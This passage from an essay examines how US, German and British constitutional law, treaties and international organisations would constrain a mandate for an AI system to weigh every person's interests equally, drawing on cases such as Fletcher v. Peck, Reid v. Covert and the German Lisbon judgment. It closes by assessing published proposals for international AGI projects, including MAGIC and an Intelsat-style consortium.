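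Contracts and completed transfers are harder to undo than statutes. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, nearly all of them bribed, sold some 35 million acres of land for about a cent and a half an acre. The next legislature cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), excerpted in Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause*, the Supreme Court accepted that one legislature can repeal another's laws but held that Georgia couldn't take the land back from later buyers who had paid for it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government had to pay damages after a new law broke its promises to savings banks. So if the Director signed five-year supply contracts with foreign health ministries, a hostile Congress could still end the programme, but the government would probably have to compensate them.

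### What the system could not take from citizens

A statute also can't override the Constitution. GPO (2017), a list from the federal printing office, records the Acts of Congress that the Supreme Court has struck down, including a ban on mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. An American would probably fail if she claimed that equal weighting discriminates against her, because the rule treats her the same as everyone else. She would do better to object to what the system would take from her.

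The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property only for public use and with just compensation. A federal programme to support raisin prices once required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. A committee could then sell these raisins to exporters or foreign governments or give them away. The Horne family refused, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it took this way.

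If the government seized a million doses from a Texas hospital and flew them to Malawi on the recommendation of a system at w = 1, it would therefore have to pay for them. At $30 a dose, that is $30 million, or about 19 cents per federal tax return. A lawyer could argue that the "public" in "public use" means the American public, though judges have read the phrase broadly. Taxes aren't takings, so Congress could raise the $30 million from taxpayers. The Takings Clause keeps the hospital from bearing the loss alone, but it doesn't prevent option D, in which citizens as a whole end up worse off.

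For other rights, compensation isn't enough. One healthy kidney can give a dying patient many years of life, and the donor usually loses much less. A system that maximized W might therefore recommend compulsory donation, which American courts would almost certainly forbid even with generous payment. This objection applies at any value of w, since the patient could be American too, but moving from w = 0 to w = 1 adds nearly eight billion possible patients, so the system would recommend forbidden donations much more often. The Constitution does let the government compel some very large sacrifices. In 1918 the Supreme Court upheld conscription while Congress was sending draftees to France.

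Germany's limit is stricter. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bundestag passed a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. Stone Sweet and colleagues explain that the Constitutional Court can invalidate any legal act that conflicts with the Basic Law. The court struck down the airliner law in 2006, holding that killing innocent passengers to save others would treat them as mere objects and violate their human dignity. A system that compared 100 deaths in the air with 1,000 on the ground would recommend firing, whatever the passengers' nationality. A German official could not lawfully follow that advice, even after a constitutional amendment, because human dignity is one of the principles that amendments may not touch. British judges can declare that an Act violates human rights, but the Act stays in force until ministers or Parliament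 change it.

### Changing the constitution

In the United States, an amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. (Two-thirds of the states can instead ask for a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened.) Either way, 38 of the 50 states must then ratify it. Any thirteen states can block it, and the thirteen least populous contain fewer than 5% of Americans. The last amendment that Congress proposed and the states promptly ratified was the Twenty-sixth, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971.

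Germany can amend its Basic Law without a referendum if two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat are in favor, currently 420 of 630 and 46 of 69. It has done so more than 60 times since 1949, and in March 2025 the two chambers took about two weeks to loosen the Basic Law's limits on borrowing. Britain has no separate procedure for constitutional amendments. An ordinary Act of Parliament could authorize the mandate and change any constitutional rule that conflicted with it, and the next Parliament could reverse both by a simple majority.

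The vaccine programme doesn't legally require an American constitutional amendment. Congress can already spend money on foreigners, choose w and create an office to apply it, so an amendment would only make the programme last longer. In Germany, a statute would probably be enough, much as it is for development aid. If the Bundestag wanted ministers to weigh everyone equally in all their decisions, it should sensibly amend their oath too, even though no court is likely to enforce the oath.

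Supporters in the United States would need a constitutional amendment for anything the Constitution now forbids, such as a weight that an ordinary majority can't lower or a power to take citizens' property without paying. They would probably also need one for an autonomous system that governs Americans with no officer who can overrule it. These are the most dangerous versions of the mandate, and an amendment would make their mistakes very hard to correct. If the drafters chose the wrong measure of benefit, 38 states would have to ratify the correction.

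Amendments aren't permanent either. National prohibition of alcohol began in January 1920, and another amendment ended it in December 1933. Officials can also ignore an amendment. Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment has forbidden states to deny citizens the vote because of race, but Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Those citizens lived in the country and could march, sue and eventually vote, but a farmer in Bangladesh would have to rely on American voters to defend an amendment that gave her interests the same weight as theirs.

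## Could a treaty or an international body carry the mandate?

With a treaty, the farmer in Bangladesh wouldn't have to rely on American voters alone, because her government could complain if the United States stopped counting her interests equally. A treaty might also reassure rival states, as the secretary hoped equal weighting would. But a treaty is a promise between governments, and whether it lets an official do anything new at home depends on the constitution of the official's country.

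### What a treaty changes in the United States

The President can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, and a treaty can expand Congress's powers. In the 1910s, federal courts struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because they thought the states should regulate hunting. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that fly between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Congress can already buy vaccines for foreigners, so the vaccine programme doesn't need a treaty. A treaty might help if the AI controlled things that states usually regulate, such as how a Texas hospital rations its beds. However, three justices wanted to narrow the treaty power in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

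A treaty can't override constitutional rights. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American airman, at a base in England, and a court-martial convicted her without a jury. An agreement with Britain allowed American military courts to try such cases. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the military could not try her. Justice Black, writing for four justices, reasoned that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress from the Constitution's limits. So a treaty that set w = 1 couldn't authorize compulsory kidney donation or let the government take a hospital's vaccine without paying.

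Many treaties, called non-self-executing, also have no effect in American courts until Congress enacts them. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners to contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their cases. Texas refused to reopen José Medellín's case, even after President Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the President's instruction bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with such judgments, but the Court read this as a promise that Congress and the President would take further action.

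A court would probably read a treaty promising to "give equal weight to every human being" the same way. The United States would owe that duty to the other parties, but the secretary couldn't cite the treaty to override a statute that reserved vaccine doses for Americans.

A treaty may also need funding, and the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, must approve every appropriation. In the early 1990s Congress banned payments to any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a full member. UNESCO did so in 2011, and the United States stopped paying its dues, 22% of the agency's budget, while remaining a member. Supporters could avoid this conflict by asking both houses to approve the agreement in an ordinary statute, as Congress did when it authorized membership in the World Bank in 1945. They would also avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

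Congress can later pass a law that breaks the treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice told the United States to stop supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but Congress approved more money for them. Americans living in Nicaragua sued and lost, because a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty in American courts. If Congress broke a treaty on AI, the other member countries could still protest, retaliate or withdraw.

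### A pesticide and a speed limit

Negotiators can't foresee every choice an AI system will face, so a treaty would probably set up a council of member states to update its instructions. Suppose the member states promised in the treaty that the system would benefit all humanity, and the council later voted for w = 1. The best American precedent on the legal force of such a vote is about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer.

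Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for critical uses the parties agreed on. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, of which up to 7,659 could be new supply and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that each country should take its stockpile into account. The Environmental Protection Agency authorized all 7,659 tons, although the American stockpile seemed large enough to cover the entire need. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued. Its expert expected the new supply to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of skin cancer.

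In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let the group sue but rejected its claim. It held that the treaty parties' later decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. If they were, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided that constitutional problem by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating. Judge Randolph imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He thought nobody would say that their agreement had changed American law.

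A council's vote for w = 1 looks a lot like that speed limit. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post written a week after the ruling, noted how much attention the constitutional warning was getting. But Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, relied mainly on the narrower point that the treaty's text had no conditions for critical uses, so the parties' decisions filled a gap rather than interpreting the text. A lawyer could argue that w = 1 interprets "benefit all humanity", but that seems a stretch, since the phrase also fits w = 0.1. The argument would be stronger if the treaty itself required equal weight and the council only explained how to measure a year of healthy life.

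Congress can choose to accept later changes to a treaty, as it did when it defined the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments", which the parties can adopt without a new ratification. But after the parties adjusted the methyl bromide deadline in 1997, Congress told the EPA to follow the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. It could do the same with an AI treaty by enacting w = 1 and reserving any later change for itself. The D.C. Circuit also left the President free to follow such decisions where statutes allow, so he could obey the council's vote wherever he could have chosen w = 1 by executive order.

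### How much power Germany can give away

Germany's Basic Law makes it easier to give powers to an international body. Article 23 allows the country to transfer sovereign powers to the European Union, and Article 24 allows it to transfer them by statute to other international organizations. An organization that ran an AI for humanity would presumably come under Article 24. But no transfer may damage the principles, including democracy, that Article 79(3) protects even from constitutional amendment.

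In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, usually called the Lisbon judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described the EU as an association of sovereign states whose citizens provide its democratic legitimacy. The Court allowed Germany to ratify the Treaty of Lisbon, but required that member states keep enough room to shape their citizens' economic, cultural and social conditions. It also reserved the right to check whether EU bodies stay within the powers that states have given them.

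Some clauses of the treaty let governments change its rules without a new ratification, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol could. German judges addressed this at an earlier stage than the American judges had. They held that the Bundestag and Bundesrat must have a proper say in such changes, and that Germany could not complete its ratification until a new law guaranteed it. If an AI council could change w by a vote, the Bundestag might likewise have to approve the change before the German member agreed to it.

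The Court has been especially protective of the budget. During the euro crisis, five professors challenged Germany's guarantees for Greece and other indebted countries. They argued partly that their right to vote would mean little if parliament gave away control of the budget. An American taxpayer would almost certainly have lacked standing, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2011) heard them. It rejected their complaints but set conditions for future aid. Parliament must approve each large aid measure individually and keep enough influence over how the money is used, according to a Bundestag research note (2011). According to another Bundestag note, the Court named no maximum sum but ruled out a permanent treaty mechanism that would make Germany liable for other states' decisions.

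A year later the Court considered the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a permanent rescue fund. It gave the "conditional yes" that, as *Judicial Restraint and the Return to Openness* recounts, many observers had predicted. Germany could join if the other members accepted that its liability would not exceed about €190 billion without its consent, and that the fund's secrecy rules would not keep information from the German parliament. An AI project that classified most of its work would have trouble meeting the second condition.

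The Court was protecting parliament's control, and it let Germany commit enormous sums to help other countries, so equal weighting doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Suppose a treaty commits Germany to pay €5 billion a year for five years for a system that recommends how to distribute vaccines at w = 1. If the Bundestag approves the sum, receives full reports and can withdraw, the treaty would probably be lawful. Now suppose that each member must instead pay whatever amount the system calculates would maximize W. Germans are far richer than most people, so the bill could be huge, and the Bundestag would have no control over it. If Germany may not accept open-ended liability for other governments' decisions, it probably may not accept it for an AI system's calculations either.

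An autonomous sovereign system would have even more trouble, because it could keep finding new tasks for itself, and in the Lisbon case the Court refused to let an international body extend its own powers. Amending the Basic Law wouldn't solve this, because the judges indicated that Germans could give up their state's sovereignty only by adopting a new constitution.

In Britain, ministers make treaties under the Crown's prerogative powers, and the House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification. A treaty doesn't change British law until Parliament passes an Act, so a minister who wanted authority for w = 1 would need the same statute with or without a treaty.

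### Staff without a country, delegates with one

Supporters might try to avoid these national duties by giving the project to an international organization. Its staff, like UN and European Commission staff, would take no instructions from any government, but someone would still have to pay them and set their goals.

| Body | Who pays | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva | Member states, roughly in proportion to national income | Each member state has one vote |
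| World Bank's main lending arm | Investors who buy its bonds, which member states' capital backs | Member states, mostly in proportion to their shares |
| European Commission | The EU budget, mostly national contributions | Each commissioner has one vote, but ministers and the European Parliament pass the laws and budget |

None of these bodies gives every person an equal vote. Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's contributions and has the same vote as Estonia. At the World Bank, the United States has about 16% of the votes and India about 3%, though India has more than four times as many people. The EU comes closest, because most of its laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Even so, Malta has one member of the European Parliament for roughly every 95,000 people, and Germany has one for every 870,000.

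A body's voting rules only partly determine whom it serves. CERN publishes its research, so a physicist in Malawi can use it even though Malawi has no vote. An AI project could share scientific discoveries the same way. Computing time and vaccine doses are harder to share, because someone must choose who gets them.

The delegates who make that choice are still bound by duties to their own countries. World Bank staff owe a duty only to the Bank, but the American member of its board votes as the Treasury instructs. Under 22 U.S.C. § 262h, the Treasury must tell the American director to oppose a loan for producing export goods if those goods are in surplus worldwide and the loan would substantially injure American producers. Suppose copper is in surplus, and a loan would raise Zambian miners' incomes by $50 million but cost American copper companies $40 million. Bank staff who weighed everyone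 equally might recommend the loan, but the American director would have to vote against it. At the ESM, the German representative must reject certain major decisions unless the Bundestag has approved them.

So an international organization frees the engineers from these duties more than it frees the people who choose w. If the board can change w by a vote, the result depends on the delegates' instructions, and many governments would instruct their delegates to protect their own citizens. The founders could make w harder to change by fixing w = 1 in the treaty. National officials would have to accept that value before signing, and they would need the same legal authority as if they were running the system themselves.

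Moving the project abroad could also make it harder to challenge. Indian farmers and fishermen sued in Washington over a coal plant financed by the World Bank's private lending arm. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that international organizations don't have absolute immunity from lawsuits in American courts. The farmers and fishermen still lost, because lower courts decided that the conduct at issue had mostly taken place in India. A patient who received no vaccine from an international AI body could easily have the same problem.

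### Whom would an international AGI project serve?

As of October 2026, no government appears to have proposed a treaty to create an international project of this kind, but researchers have published several designs. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a secure facility, created by treaty, that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Every member state would ban such work elsewhere. The paper argues that the United States and China could lead the effort with a group of supporting countries, and that other nations must be able to join.

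MAGIC would distribute its benefits "equitably" among the states that signed, which would exclude people whose governments hadn't. Fairness between states also differs from fairness between people. If each member state received an equal share, the 10,000 or so people of Tuvalu would get as much as India's 1.4 billion. Hausenloy and colleagues expected scientific breakthroughs to come first, and these cost almost nothing to share, so the formula might not matter at the start, but it would once the systems could do much of the world's paid work.

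They also didn't propose a voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, promises the world "democratic oversight" of the technology. It would let innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and good for humanity. Those leaders would still answer to their own countries, and some don't answer to voters at all.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, goes into much more detail. The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Each country's share of the vote depended on how much it used the system. The United States started with 60.1%, partly because the estimates of use included long-distance calls to places like Hawaii and Guam. Under the first agreement, its share could not fall below 50.5%, though important decisions also needed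 some votes from allies. A new agreement in 1973 capped the US share at 40%.

The Americans chose this arrangement for national reasons. They wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and they kept the UN out of the negotiations partly because they expected it to favor one vote per country. Yet Intelsat served poor countries that a planned commercial network would probably have neglected, and its pricing rules kept their costs down. When the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001. Foreigners gained a lot from a policy that was never meant to weigh their interests equally, but only as long as the policy suited the countries in charge.

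Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The stated aim is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity", but votes would be allocated according to equity, most of which members would buy. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Half of that would be split equally between those countries and half by population. Companies and countries that joined later could buy the remaining 23%.

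The next table shows how this would work out per person if about 195 countries were in good standing and shared the 10%.

| Country or group | Equity | People | Equity per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 342 million | 0.15% |
| Other eight founders | 15% | about 420 million | 0.04% |
| Azerbaijan | about 0.03% | about 10 million | 0.003% |

Each American would have nearly 50 times as large a stake as the girl in the Azerbaijani village. This isn't necessarily unfair as a return on investment, because Americans would pay for most of their stake and hers would be free. But the shares would be far from equal, and her government would receive the money on her behalf.

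Setting the broad limits on the AI's goals would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States would need at least 14.7 points from others, who couldn't reach two-thirds without it. This protection has a possible gap, because companies would own equity but have no vote. If their shares were left out of the count and they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. Under Forethought's summary of the plan, the limits would also need agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, which would close the gap, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

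The draft suggests that the limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. That would rule out a system that serves only Americans, but not one that counted the founders' roughly 760 million people in full and everyone else at a tenth. Countries in good standing would get a "fair share" of newly valuable resources and a promise, close to the no-harm order, that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would get neither. A mandate to serve all of humanity couldn't cut people off because their government had trained a forbidden model.

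Forethought admits that such a small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It defends the arrangement as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, and thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate but less likely to happen. The draft treaty is also temporary. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated their first agreement, and the American share fell, as everyone had expected at signing. With AGI, the leading country's advantage might grow before the renegotiation, leaving it much less reason to give up votes.
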